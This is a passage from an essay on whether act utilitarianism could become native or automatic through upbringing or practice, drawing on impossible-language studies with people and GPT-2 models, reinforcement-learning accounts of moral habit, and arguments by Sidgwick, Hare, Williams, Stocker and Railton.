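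In *Learning the Impossible*, Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993) taught an invented language, Epun, to Christopher, a man with a remarkable gift for languages who knew at least sixteen foreign ones to some degree. They began with ordinary constructions to put him at ease, then added strange ones. Speakers of Epun negate a sentence by putting the verb before the subject, without a word for "not", and form the past tense by moving the object to the front. These rules are odd, but they still refer to the grammatical parts of a sentence. The rule for emphasis depends on counting words, which linguists think no natural grammar does. A small control group learned the same material.

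*Language Re-generation* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people fail to learn grammars that break the principles of natural languages, but notes that it studied only one person. Christopher was also an adult with an unusual mind, so his difficulties are weak evidence about whether an ordinary child exposed to Epun from birth would learn it.

In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues used brain imaging to compare how people learn real rules of Italian and invented, "impossible" ones, some of which involved counting word positions. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that the subjects learned the impossible rules about as accurately and quickly as the real ones. But Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) note in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* that other linguists have cited the scans as evidence that people use different brain regions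 for the two kinds of grammar. If both descriptions are right, an adult can master an impossible grammar by treating it as a puzzle. A convert to utilitarianism who works out the answer to each dilemma may be doing much the same.

People can process an invented language as a language rather than as a puzzle, though. *Constructed Languages Are Processed by the Same Brain Mechanisms as Natural Languages* (Malik-Moraleda et al., 2025) reports this result from brain scans of people who speak invented languages. Reading computer code, by contrast, relies on a different network, which MIT News describes as one the brain often uses for difficult cognitive tasks. The ordinary language system can evidently handle a language that someone invented, but it may not handle one with an unnatural grammar.

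### Language models as learners

Because nobody can ethically raise a child on an impossible grammar, researchers have turned to language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. The usual measure of how well a model has learned a language is its perplexity on sentences it has not seen. For a text of *N* words, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th word before seeing it:

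perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Lower is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on English and on altered versions of it. In some versions the words of each sentence were shuffled or reversed. In others the marker of a verb's number was moved four words to the right, so that in "They clean his very messy books" the plural marker came after "books". The models learned English most efficiently and random shuffles worst. This went against Chomsky's claim that such models learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

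Later studies have disputed this result. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, objected that the models had learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English, and that the hardest one was random, so it had no structure to learn. Ziv and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine languages and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and impossible versions equally easily. But *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that small GPT-2 models ended with roughly twice the prediction error on two impossible languages as on natural language.

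Size and previous training also seem to matter. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much higher a model's perplexity was on an impossible language than on its ordinary counterpart. When the impossible rule involved counting words, the difference was 33 per cent for GPT-2 but only about 1 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). For random shuffles, the larger model's perplexity was still 39 per cent higher. However, the large models had already learned ordinary language before they were fine-tuned, so they are more like adults learning a second language than like infants. Their success is little evidence of whether a model could learn the same grammar as part of its first language.

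Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-wrote the 2024 study, think the models have soft biases, which make some grammars easier to learn without ruling out the others, and that human learners may have them too. A soft moral bias would be a default that upbringing can override, though perhaps only if parents set an unusually consistent example. We cannot tell from the models whether children's biases are soft, in language or in morality.

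### Whether learned grammar can become acquired grammar

Adult converts resemble second-language learners, and researchers have long disagreed about what happens to the rules these learners study. The linguist Stephen Krashen distinguishes acquisition, which happens unconsciously through understanding speech, from learning, which is conscious knowledge of rules. In his view, learned knowledge never becomes acquired knowledge, and speakers can use it only as a monitor to check their sentences when they have time. A student may know that English verbs take *-s* after "she" and write it correctly in a test, but still say "she go" in conversation.

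Robert DeKeyser holds that with enough of the right practice, the student can learn to use the rule quickly and without thinking, so that it serves the same purpose as acquired knowledge. Rod Ellis and Nick Ellis take positions in between. Rod Ellis holds that a conscious rule can become unconscious knowledge if the learner is developmentally ready for it. Nick Ellis puts more weight on attention. In his view, knowing the rule makes a learner notice the *-s* in other people's speech, and she then picks it up from what she hears.

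These positions suggest three different ways a convert to act utilitarianism might change. On a view like Krashen's, she would always recoil first from pushing the man off the footbridge, then correct herself. On DeKeyser's view, practice could eventually make "he should push" her immediate response. On Nick Ellis's view, the theory would change her mainly by making her notice things, such as the suffering of people far away, and she would respond to them with ordinary sympathy. That could make her much more generous without changing her mind about the footbridge.

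Brain recordings do not settle whether adults can learn a language natively from explicit rules. *Second Language Processing Shows Increased Native-Like Neural Responses* describes adults who learned a small artificial language and whose brain responses to it became more like a native speaker's after months without exposure. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adults can only ever use a new language by consciously checking it against rules. But people who learn a language also hear and use it, so Krashen could answer that they acquired the grammar from the sentences and not from the rules. A convert to a moral theory would find it even harder to tell whether she had learned from the rules or from practice, because she gets far less practice. A language learner may hear hundreds of sentences in a day, while few people ever have to decide whether to kill one person to save several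 others.

### From an invented language to an invented morality

Native Esperanto shows that children can learn a system without studying it, even if one person invented it and set it out in a book. The case that act utilitarianism could be learned this way is weaker, because Zamenhof built Esperanto from languages that children already learned, while act utilitarianism deliberately departs from common morality. A theory like Ross's, which organises duties that most people already recognise, is a closer moral counterpart of Esperanto. Act utilitarianism may be more like Epun, which was designed to break universal principles of grammar, although nobody has shown that act utilitarianism breaks any universal principle of morality.

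Bilingual children also have an advantage that children with two moralities would lack. A girl can speak Esperanto to her father and Finnish to her mother without contradicting herself. But if her father thinks the bystander must push and her mother thinks the bystander must not, she cannot agree with both, because they are judging the same act.

The language cases suggest that children raised on act utilitarianism might well learn an altered version of it, though no study has tested this on children. Some changes would come from the morality around them, just as the double negative used by Lindstedt's daughter came from Finnish, so a child might care a great deal about the total good and still object to the push. Other changes might simplify the theory. A child might think it good to do the most good without thinking it wrong to do less, because her parents seldom blamed her for falling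 slightly short. She might also apply the theory more strictly than her parents do, and give her brother's toys to a poorer child because they had told her to do whatever helps most.

Bergen's method of comparing children with different second languages could help to explain such changes. If children altered the theory in different ways depending on their neighbours' morality, the neighbours would be the likely cause, but if they all altered it in the same way, that would suggest a cause in the children themselves. The method works worst for the footbridge case, because few neighbourhoods would differ on it.

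Altering utilitarianism can also turn it into a different theory, whereas Esperanto without *-n* is still recognisably Esperanto. A child who gives independent weight to a ban on pushing people off bridges is no longer an act utilitarian, even if she learned her morality from act utilitarians and holds it natively. Zamenhof once let Esperanto speakers vote on whether to keep *-n*, and they kept it. The child's parents could not settle their disagreement with her by a vote, since they believe that the theory is true and that she has made a mistake.

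## How a taught rule could become automatic

DeKeyser thinks that practice can turn a studied grammar rule into something a speaker uses without thinking. Philosophers have made similar claims about morality since Aristotle. If they are right, an adult could learn to apply act utilitarianism automatically by living by it, and parents could have a child practise it from the start. But practice might also leave the learner with something else, such as habits that usually agree with the theory.

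### Habits before reasons

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that we become just by doing just acts, as we become builders by building. This looks circular, because someone who does just acts would already seem to be just. Aristotle replies that a boy can write a correct sentence by luck, or because someone tells him what to put, but he is literate only when he writes it from his own knowledge. Similarly, a just person knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a settled character.

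Aristotle's learner starts without a theory. She has her own pleasures and pains, and adults make her share her toys. Practice changes what she enjoys, and Myles Burnyeat's *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980) argues that it also gives her knowledge. Aristotle distinguishes knowing *that* an act is a fine thing to do from knowing *why* it is. On Burnyeat's reading, a child first takes her parents' word that sharing is fine, then finds out for herself by doing it and coming to enjoy it. Only then is she ready to learn why. She never learns a formula, because Aristotle thought that general statements about conduct hold only in outline, and that people must judge what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do.

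A convert to act utilitarianism learns the reasons before the experience that should precede them. She has learned from Bentham's theory why the bystander should push the man off the footbridge, but she has never experienced the push as a fine thing to do. Aristotle had little hope that argument would work on people whose upbringing had not prepared them for it. He compared people who philosophise about virtue without practising it to patients who listen carefully to their doctor and then ignore the advice.

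A child of utilitarian parents could at least learn in the order Aristotle described, by doing the most helpful thing for years before anyone explained the theory. She would probably come to enjoy helping, but it is harder to see how she could come to enjoy maximizing total well-being, because she would seldom find out whether she had done so.

### From rule to skill

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how a learner who starts with a stated rule progresses through five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver changes gear at the speed her instructor gives her. As an advanced beginner, she also listens to the engine, which nobody can teach her by rule. A competent driver has too much to attend to, so she picks a goal and a plan, and begins to care how they turn out. A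 proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a bend too fast but still has to decide what to do about it, while an expert eases off without having to decide.

The brothers later applied this scheme to ethics. Someone who begins with a rule against lying may, with enough experience, tell the truth or lie as the situation requires without consulting any principle. They thought such an expert responds to the situation's resemblance to many earlier ones and no longer uses the rule, even unconsciously.

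If an expert no longer uses the rule she was first taught, it is hard to say what would make her responses utilitarian. It would have to be the feedback she has had since. A driver who takes a bend too fast discovers her mistake within seconds, but someone who keeps a promise will probably never find out that breaking it would have done slightly more good. She will know whether her friends were pleased, but most of them judge by ordinary morality, not utilitarianism.

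Julia Annas agrees that virtue develops like a skill but thinks that the learner keeps her reasons. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) she distinguishes skill from routine. Someone who drives to work by routine may find herself heading there on a Saturday. A good pianist also plays without deciding where to put each finger, but she can change how she plays a passage and tell a pupil why. In Annas's account, a learner starts by copying someone but has to understand what she is copying to improve. With practice she no longer needs to think of her reasons before she acts, but she can still give them.

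This is a more promising model for a convert. She might see immediately that the bystander should push and, if asked, explain that five lives contain more well-being than one. But people's explanations are a poor guide to the principles they judged by, so a better sign of skill would be that her verdicts changed appropriately when the facts did.

### Compiled rules and remembered answers

Cognitive psychologists call the change from a stated rule to an automatic one proceduralisation. In John Anderson's *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), a learner begins with declarative knowledge, or facts she can state. She applies them one step at a time, often repeating them to herself. Practice turns the facts into procedures of the form "if the situation is this, do that", and merges steps that regularly follow one another. Eventually she can act without recalling the original statement, and may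 forget it. DeKeyser's account of second-language learning draws on this theory.

For act utilitarianism, the stated procedure would be to list the available acts, estimate the results of each, add up the well-being and choose the act with the highest total. Some of these steps are the same every time, and practice could make them quick. For example, a convert might automatically wonder who else an act affects. But estimating the results takes different knowledge in each case, so practice can make much less of that step automatic.

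Someone who has learned a moral theory may also become fast by remembering answers. Gordon Logan argued that this is how people usually come to do a task automatically. In one of his experiments, people checked sums such as A + 2 = C. At first they counted through the alphabet, so larger numbers took them longer. After much practice they remembered the answers. But when Logan and Stuart Klapp (1991) gave practised people sums with new letters, they had to count again. A philosophy student who has discussed the footbridge dilemma a hundred times may likewise say "push" instantly because she remembers the answer. To find out whether she can also apply the theory quickly, a researcher would have to give her an unfamiliar dilemma and very little time.

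It is difficult to prevent deliberation with a time limit. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) points out that experimenters usually start the clock on the screen where people choose, so participants can think while they read the instructions. The limit is typically five to ten seconds, which is long enough to work out that five is more than one.

### Values for acts and values for outcomes

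In 2013, two psychologists independently proposed a more exact account of what a person stores through moral practice. Cushman, in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, and Crockett, in *Models of morality*, borrowed a distinction from machine learning research. In model-based learning, a person learns what leads to what, and chooses an act by working out its probable results. In model-free learning, she stores a value for each kind of act based on how it has turned out before. The next time she can do it, she feels drawn to it or put off, without considering what it will lead to this time.

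Researchers separate the two with a procedure called devaluation. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in eating, and then return it to the lever. Sometimes the rat keeps pressing, because the act has kept its value even though the food no longer has any. Under other conditions the rat stops, so rats seem to learn in both ways.

The basic rule for updating a stored value is:

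*V* becomes *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

Here *V* is the value stored for a kind of act, *r* is how well the latest act of that kind turned out, and *a* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the actual result and the one the learner expected. In Cushman's example, a stored value of 1.3 rises to 1.5 after a result of 2.0.

Suppose that a small girl has no feelings about pushing people, so *V* = 0, and that *a* = 0.2. She pushes other children five times, and each time somebody cries or scolds her, which counts as −1. Her sixth push knocks a friend out of the way of a bicycle, which counts as +1.

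| Push | Result | *V* before | *V* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.49 | −0.59 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.59 | −0.67 |
| 6 | +1 | −0.67 | −0.34 |

When her friend needs a push, the act has a value of about −0.67, so it feels wrong even though it would help. The rescue halves her aversion to about −0.34, so the next push will still feel wrong, even if it would help too. It would take two more successes in a row to bring *V* above zero.

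Cushman thinks this is roughly why people object to the footbridge push. Most pushes they have made or seen ended badly, whereas flipping a switch has no such history. People can also acquire these values by watching others or by being told what happens. He explains the distinction between means and side effects similarly, by treating the choice of a goal as an act with its own stored value. To stop the trolley with the man's body, the bystander has to adopt the goal of harming him, and adopting that goal has usually turned out badly.

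The best evidence for stored values comes from acts that people know to be harmless. Cushman and his colleagues had volunteers perform such acts, including firing a heavy fake gun at the experimenter's face. This narrowed the volunteers' blood vessels, a sign of aversion, more than watching someone else do the same thing or making similar movements that did not look harmful. In other research that Cushman describes, people rated how much it would upset them to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife and to see a footballer break his leg. Dislike of the harmless stabbing strongly predicted rejection of utilitarian verdicts on dilemmas, even when the two tests were two years apart, while dislike of seeing the injury predicted it weakly or not at all.

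*Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Explain Deontological Moral Judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) raises three objections to the model-free account. First, people learn to dislike many acts that they do not consider wrong, so a moral judgment must involve more than a negative stored value. Second, the account's explanation of why intention matters relies on unsupported assumptions. Third, there was little evidence for a central prediction of the account, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments. The third objection matters most here because any attempt to train a person into act utilitarianism relies on that prediction.

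Crockett adds a third, Pavlovian system, which produces fixed reactions such as holding back when people expect something bad. She thinks it also affects how people reason about a dilemma, because they tend to abandon a line of thought when it reaches something terrible. In the switch case, they can stop thinking about the man on the side track and still count the five who would be saved. In the footbridge case, the five are saved only through the man's death, so people who stop thinking at that point don't get as far as the rescue. Experience can change what a person expects to be terrible, but on Crockett's account it does not change the tendency to recoil from such things. A convert might therefore keep some aversion to pushing the man, however long she practised.

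### What a habit attaches to

Even if practice could change every stored value, act utilitarianism would be awkward to store. A habit attaches to a kind of act, while the theory judges each act by its total consequences. If a proportion *p* of the girl's pushes turn out well (+1) and the rest badly (−1), *V* will settle around 2*p* − 1. With one good push in a hundred, that is −0.98. This is a reasonable summary of pushing, but it is the same for the ninety-nine pushes that hurt someone and the one that saves a life, which an act utilitarian has to tell apart.

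A utilitarian might answer that the kinds of act could be narrower. Cushman notes that stored values depend on context, so people mind swinging a hammer at a shin but not at a nail. Perhaps "pushing someone when it will save five others" could acquire a positive value. But the narrower the kinds, the less experience a learner has of each. If she put acts in different kinds whenever their consequences differed, she would meet most kinds only once, and would have no stored value to guide her when she did.

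She could instead form a habit of doing whatever produces the most good. That kind of act would always deserve a good value, but she can't recognise one until she has worked out the consequences, which a habit is supposed to spare her from doing. Common morality has an advantage here because a rule like "Do not push people" describes an act she can recognise at a glance.

Omissions are a further problem because, as Cushman explains, model-free learning stores values mainly for actions and hardly any for doing nothing. In a brain-imaging study he describes, people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly showed more activity in regions associated with deliberate control, but there was no such relation for harmful actions. If Cushman is right, habit would not make anyone feel guilty about leaving the five to die, and an act utilitarian would have to deliberate before she felt that guilt.

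In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) argues that good intuitions require good data, meaning a representative set of cases, and a good trainer, meaning feedback that reflects the values one wants to learn. Everyday life provides an act utilitarian with little of either, because few cases arise in which harming one person saves several, and most of the feedback comes from people nearby. If a girl spends her pocket money on sweets for her friends, they thank her, but the people abroad whom the money could have helped more won't complain to her.

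Parents could partly make up for a child's lack of direct experience by talking. Crockett suggests that people can retrain their stored values by imagining what an act would lead to, much as some computer programs learn from simulated experience. A family that regularly talked about distant strangers, and about what its money could do for them, would teach the child about results she would not otherwise encounter. She might come to feel uneasy about buying expensive shoes, but her unease would be about that kind of purchase, and would probably persist even on the rare occasion when buying the shoes did the most good.

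So practice may well instil rules of thumb rather than the theory. Cushman compares stored values to rule utilitarianism, since each compresses a lot of experience into a simple policy that tends to work out well. Hare, in his two-level theory, and Railton, in his account of the "sophisticated consequentialist", both defend relying on such policies. But someone who has acquired only the policies judges by them, and would side with Ross about the promise.

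A version of the devaluation test could show whether a convert had internalised the theory or only formed a habit through practice. Suppose she has given a tenth of her income to the same charity for years because it did more good than any other, and then learns that it has more money than it can use. If she had internalised the theory, she would lose the urge to give to it as soon as she understood this, and would feel that the money should go elsewhere. If she had only formed a habit, she would feel guilty when she cancelled the payment, even though she knew that cancelling was right.

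### Making the calculation itself a habit

Cushman also describes a possibility that is more favourable to the utilitarian. Mental acts, such as bringing a rule to mind, can also acquire stored values. A person might therefore form a habit of considering consequences, and would then think through the details of each case.

In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn to prefer one way of deciding to another. Their 130 participants imagined working for a railway and directed a runaway wagon 125 times. On one track it might kill a colleague, and on the other it might explode in a reservoir and give about 100 people a disease that kills around 2 per cent of them. Steering away from the colleague followed moral rules and the boss's orders, while steering towards him put fewer lives at risk. In 30 per cent of trials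 a computer error sent the wagon the wrong way.

The errors helped distinguish the two kinds of learning. A model-free learner repeats a choice that led to a good result, even if the result was due to an error, while a model-based learner takes the error into account. The participants showed some of both. When the wagon had gone where they sent it, they repeated their choice 90 per cent of the time after a good result and 87 per cent after a bad one. After an error, the result made no difference to how often they repeated their choice.

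These effects are small, and because everyone faced the same dilemma throughout, participants may have learned only which track had recently been safer. An earlier study by Maier and others, which Tahmasebi and colleagues cite, is more encouraging because what people learned about relying on rules or on costs and benefits carried over to a real donation.

Even so, a habit of weighing costs and benefits is only a decision procedure, and Tahmasebi and colleagues note that in some environments people do more good by following rules. Someone who learned from results might therefore stop calculating after it had turned out badly a few times. A committed utilitarian would still believe that the best outcome was what mattered, and would conclude that she was bad at predicting it.

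### Whether intuition can follow consequences

All this assumes that quick moral reactions come from stored values. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, thinks that many of them come from an unconscious model of the situation. He allows that some behaviour is mere habit, such as flipping the light switch on his way down to the cellar to replace a dead bulb. He would stop doing this if the bulb stayed dead for several weeks. But philosophers and psychologists who have thought about trolley cases for years still mostly feel that pushing the man is worse than diverting the trolley. Railton takes this as a sign that the feeling rests on something more substantial than habit, and compares it to a native speaker's sense that a sentence is odd.

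If he is right, practice could give a convert more than rules of thumb. Someone with a good enough model of the consequences of her acts could see at once that a familiar kind of act would do harm this time, just as a driver who knows the town can take a new route when a road is closed.

Railton tested his idea informally on his ethics students, with around forty voting in each poll.

| Case | How the one person dies | Students who would act |
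|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley hits him on the side track | 85% |
| Wave | He misreads a wave meant to warn the five, and steps onto the track | 87% |
| Footbridge | The bystander pushes him in front of the trolley | 41% |
| Beckon | The bystander beckons him onto the track, where his body stops the trolley | 42% |
| Bus | A passenger pushes him onto a suicide bomber who is about to board | 70% |

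The students objected in Beckon and not in Bus, the opposite of what we would expect if they had been reacting to a stored value for pushing. Cushman could reply that beckoning the man involves adopting the goal of harming him. But so does diverting the trolley onto the loop where a man's body will stop it, and 90 per cent of Railton's students approved of that. The majority was much smaller in the web survey by Hauser and colleagues, so this part of the argument depends a good deal on who is asked.

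The students' reactions were flexible but not utilitarian, because they did not respond only to consequences. Railton also asked whether they would trust a friend more or less after learning what the friend had done. Nobody would trust a friend more for pushing the man off the footbridge, and 78 per cent would trust the friend less, although 41 per cent had said that pushing was the thing to do. Railton infers that people's intuitions take account of what an act reveals about the person who does it. He thinks this is sensible, because someone who could easily push a man to his death is probably callous. To an act utilitarian, however, the friend's callousness matters to whether the push was right only insofar as it affects well-being.

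Railton's students did change their minds about driverless cars. He asked whether a car should swerve to save five pedestrians if that would kill its passenger, and 38 per cent said yes. He then asked whether they had pictured themselves inside the car or outside it, and most had pictured themselves inside. When he repeated the original question, 57 per cent said yes, and a week later 63 per cent did. Looking at the case from other people's positions seems to have moved them towards the utilitarian answer without any reward or punishment. But they had seen how their classmates voted each time, which may have influenced them, and the votes don't show whether the students' first reactions had changed or only their considered opinions.

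Replying to an earlier paper by Railton, Greene agrees that sophisticated learning can lie behind an intuition. But he distinguishes flexibility in forming an intuition from flexibility in using it. A person's horror of pushing someone off a footbridge may have formed over years of varied experience, yet when she faces that choice, she can overrule the horror but cannot make it go away. Greene thinks this would be true even if an unconscious model produced the horror. He suggests that if English grammar changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong to us, however well we understood the change.

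*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes the related argument against Railton that philosophers still need reasons to trust an intuition even if a sophisticated process produced it. This is an objection to using intuitions as evidence, and it leaves open whether someone could acquire utilitarian intuitions.

Greene's comparison with grammar suggests that converts to a moral theory would struggle to make it automatic, because they already have a model of right and wrong and cannot rewrite it by deciding to. A child might find it easier. If she based her first model only on how well or badly everyone fared, her intuitions would be as hard to dislodge as other people's, and common morality would seem wrong to her. But she would have to learn from her parents' example that nothing else counts, and their own habits and intuitions would shape that example.

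## Whether anyone could live by act utilitarianism: the philosophers' arguments

Suppose that practice or an unusual childhood did make act utilitarianism automatic in someone. Philosophers have long argued about whether she could live that way, and some of the most serious doubts have come from utilitarians. Their arguments are easy to confuse, because they support three different conclusions:

- People cannot internalise act utilitarianism.
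- People should not internalise it, because the results would be bad.
- Act utilitarianism is false.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. People cannot help seeing the sun move across the sky, although the earth is turning. A climber may have a poor chance of jumping a crevasse and still do better not to believe it.

Only the first conclusion would rule out a native act utilitarian, but the second matters in practice. The parents most likely to raise a child on the theory are utilitarians, and if raising her that way would do less good than an ordinary upbringing, then by their own standard they ought not to do it.

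### Sidgwick on keeping the doctrine private

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, considers a utilitarian who lives among people with ordinary morality and sees that an exception to one of their rules would do good. Often he can say so openly. For example, he might think it right to lie when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. Misleading the questioner is useful, and if people learn to distrust such answers, the ballot stays secret. These reasons hold for every voter, so he has found a better and more complicated rule, which he can want everyone to follow.

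Other acts do good only while they are rare. Sidgwick compares celibacy with lying. Everybody can approve of a few people staying single, because the desire to marry will keep up the population whatever people think of celibacy. But people refrain from lying largely because they believe it is wrong. If they all came to approve of the occasional useful lie, that belief would decay. A utilitarian might therefore do good by telling such a lie and harm by defending it. The argument runs:

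1. The right act is the one that does the most good.
2. Recommending an act in public has its own consequences, which may be worse than those of the act.
3. Most people would apply utilitarianism badly, because its calculations are complex and indefinite.
4. So it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly, and even to keep most people away from the theory.

Sidgwick added that utilitarians should keep this conclusion fairly secret too. Bernard Williams called the position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because an enlightened few would manage everyone else's morality.

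Sidgwick gave much of the reply himself. He thought the cases were rare and that secrecy usually does harm by utilitarian standards, because disapproval cannot restrain acts that nobody knows about and because concealing acts makes a person less honest. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend him further in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that accepting the possibility of a secret morality helps explain why we should accept consequentialism even while we disapprove of some of its implications.

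Sidgwick's argument applies to spreading the theory in a society that already has another morality. He says these difficulties would vanish in a community of enlightened utilitarians, because nobody there could expect others to act on different principles. He adds that every utilitarian must hope for such a community. But the first utilitarian parents would not live in one. If they kept their doctrine private, as he sometimes recommends, their daughter would grow up with common morality.

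### Hare's archangel and prole

In his lecture *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978), R. M. Hare, the critic of Rawls, proposes that one person could combine common morality with utilitarianism by thinking at two levels. At the critical level, she looks for a judgment she could accept in the position of anyone the act affects. Hare argues that only the act that does best for all of them passes this test, so critical thinking leads to act-utilitarian verdicts. At the intuitive level, she relies on simple principles, such as "keep your promises", and feels bad when she breaks them.

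Hare imagines a being who uses only one of the levels in each case. The archangel knows everything, has no bias, and works out the best act in an instant, so he needs no principles. The prole, named after the lower class in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, cannot think critically at all and has to get his principles from other people, by education or imitation. Real people are a mixture. Hare's advice to them rests on four claims about human beings:

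1. They can learn only fairly simple principles, even if they need not be able to state them.
2. Without principles that cover many situations, they would meet each new one unprepared, like a driver who had forgotten everything she had learned and had to decide afresh at every moment what to do with the wheel.
3. When they calculate under stress, they make mistakes and favour themselves.
4. They therefore act as an archangel would more often if they have been trained in good simple principles and save critical thinking for choosing the principles and resolving conflicts between them.

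Hare wants the training to go deep. In one of his examples, he is smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage, and the guards ask what is in the trunk. He lies and feels guilty, even though he is certain that he ought to lie. He says he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt. He also refuses to call his principles "rules of thumb", because an engineer feels no guilt when he departs from a rule of thumb.

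He also doesn't think a principle is bad just because somebody can imagine a case in which it does harm. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, it is rational to wear one. He thinks parents should likewise judge a principle by the likely consequences, in the world as it is, of instilling it in their children. On this view, if a child recoils from pushing the man off the footbridge, her utilitarian parents have done their job well. But she would have only the everyday principles, so she would not be a native act utilitarian.

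McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that simple principles conflict too often for critical thinking to be occasional. In Hare's own example, a father has promised his children a picnic when an old friend from Australia turns up for one afternoon and wants to see Oxford. If a father needs an act-utilitarian calculation to settle that, he will need one most weeks, and the results will repeatedly conflict with the feelings his upbringing gave him. McDonough follows the philosopher J. O. Urmson in thinking that people actually settle such conflicts by judgment, weighing the general welfare as only one of several considerations.

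In McDonough's most painful case, which Hare also discusses, a man who has escaped from a burning plane has time to rescue either his son or a surgeon who could save many of the injured. Hare expects him to rescue his son, because a good upbringing instils strong family loyalty. But if the man later thinks critically, he may have to conclude that he did wrong. McDonough calls an education with this result "schizophrenic", using the word loosely to mean a divided mind.

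Hare can reply that such crashes are very rare and that decent people feel torn under any morality. That seems a fair answer about the crash, but it is less convincing about the picnic. The reply also depends on how often principles conflict, which neither philosopher tried to count.

### Williams on integrity

Williams makes his most famous objection through two cases in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, someone more eager to do the research will take it. Jim, a traveller in South America, meets an officer who is about to shoot twenty innocent people. As a courtesy to Jim, the officer offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Act utilitarianism requires George to take the job and Jim to shoot.

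Hare took the example of Jim to be an appeal to readers' qualms, and answered that they should have qualms but that Jim should still shoot. This misses the point, since Williams also thought that the utilitarian was probably right about Jim. His complaint was about how a utilitarian reaches the answer:

1. A person's deepest convictions and projects give his life its shape.
2. Act utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so George's duty depends on what the other chemist would do.
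3. George must therefore treat his opposition to these weapons as one more source of satisfaction or distress, to be set aside whenever the total is against it.
4. Nobody can regard his deepest convictions like that without becoming alienated from them.
5. So nobody can live by act utilitarianism and keep his integrity.

The best reply comes from an earlier paper, Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). Railton points out that how much a morality disrupts people's lives depends on how bad the world is, what other people do, and what institutions exist. Everyone may have to help after a disaster if there is no organised relief, but untrained volunteers would mostly get in the way of a good public system. He adds that people form their deepest projects in a particular family and class, often when young, and that some projects deserve to be disrupted. For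 example, many men found it disruptive when women demanded equality.

These points make the theory easier to live with, but George still has to take the job. There is another answer for a native learner. George opposed chemical weapons before he met the utilitarian argument. If a girl's deepest conviction from childhood had been that everyone's welfare matters equally, she would not have to stand back from it to follow the theory. Williams partly anticipated this when he argued that nobody can have only the project of advancing everyone's projects, because there would be nothing to advance unless people also wanted other things. So she would also need friends, work and interests, and would have to be ready to give up any of them. We cannot tell from Williams's examples how she would feel about that, because George and Jim grew up with the usual morality.

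### Holding both levels at once

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (Williams, 1985), Williams also attacked the idea that one person can think at both of Hare's levels. His argument can be put like this:

1. Honesty and loyalty have their good effects only in people who value them for their own sake.
2. At the critical level, a person regards her honesty and loyalty as devices for producing good results.
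3. She cannot fully value them for their own sake while she regards them as devices, and she cannot forget at will what she has concluded.
4. So either the theory will weaken her honesty and loyalty, or they will stop her from taking the theory seriously.

Sidgwick avoided the problem by giving the theory to some people and common morality to others. Hare gives both to the same person at different times, reserving critical thinking for when she is calm and has time. Williams thought this was a pretence, since the person who reflects on her loyalty is the same person who must be loyal. In *The point of view of the universe* (Williams, 2009), an essay on Sidgwick, Williams similarly objects that the impartial standpoint separates the theory's justification from the dispositions that make up a person's moral character.

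The claim that people cannot hold both attitudes is psychological, and Hare's lie to the border guards is a small piece of evidence against it. He understood exactly what his guilt was for and still expected to feel it. But he had learned honesty from people who presumably thought that lying was just wrong. It is harder to say whether a child would still feel guilt if her parents regarded it as a useful device and sometimes let her see that they did.

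### Motives and reasons

Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, applied a similar criticism to most of modern moral philosophy. In his best-known example, you are bored in hospital and a friend comes to visit. You thank him, and gradually realise that he means it when he says he came because it was the right thing to do. The visit now seems worth much less. The argument is:

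1. It is good for people to be moved by what they value and to value what moves them.
2. Love and friendship involve acting for the sake of a particular person.
3. According to modern theories, what ultimately justifies such acts is something more general, such as duty or total happiness.
4. Someone moved only by that general reason misses out on love and friendship, which are among the best things in life.
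5. Someone moved by his friend is not moved by what the theory says is valuable.
6. So people who accept these theories will have either a split between motives and reasons or a deeply impoverished life.

In his 1984 article, Railton mainly tries to show that the split can be harmless. He begins with John, an attentive husband, who explains that people should help others when they are especially well placed to do so, and that nobody knows his wife's needs better than he does. His wife might reasonably be hurt to hear this. Juan says that he loves his wife, Linda, and that doing things for her is almost part of him. When a friend asks about the needier people he could help, Juan replies that the world would be worse if nobody could have a marriage like theirs, but that family cannot always come first.

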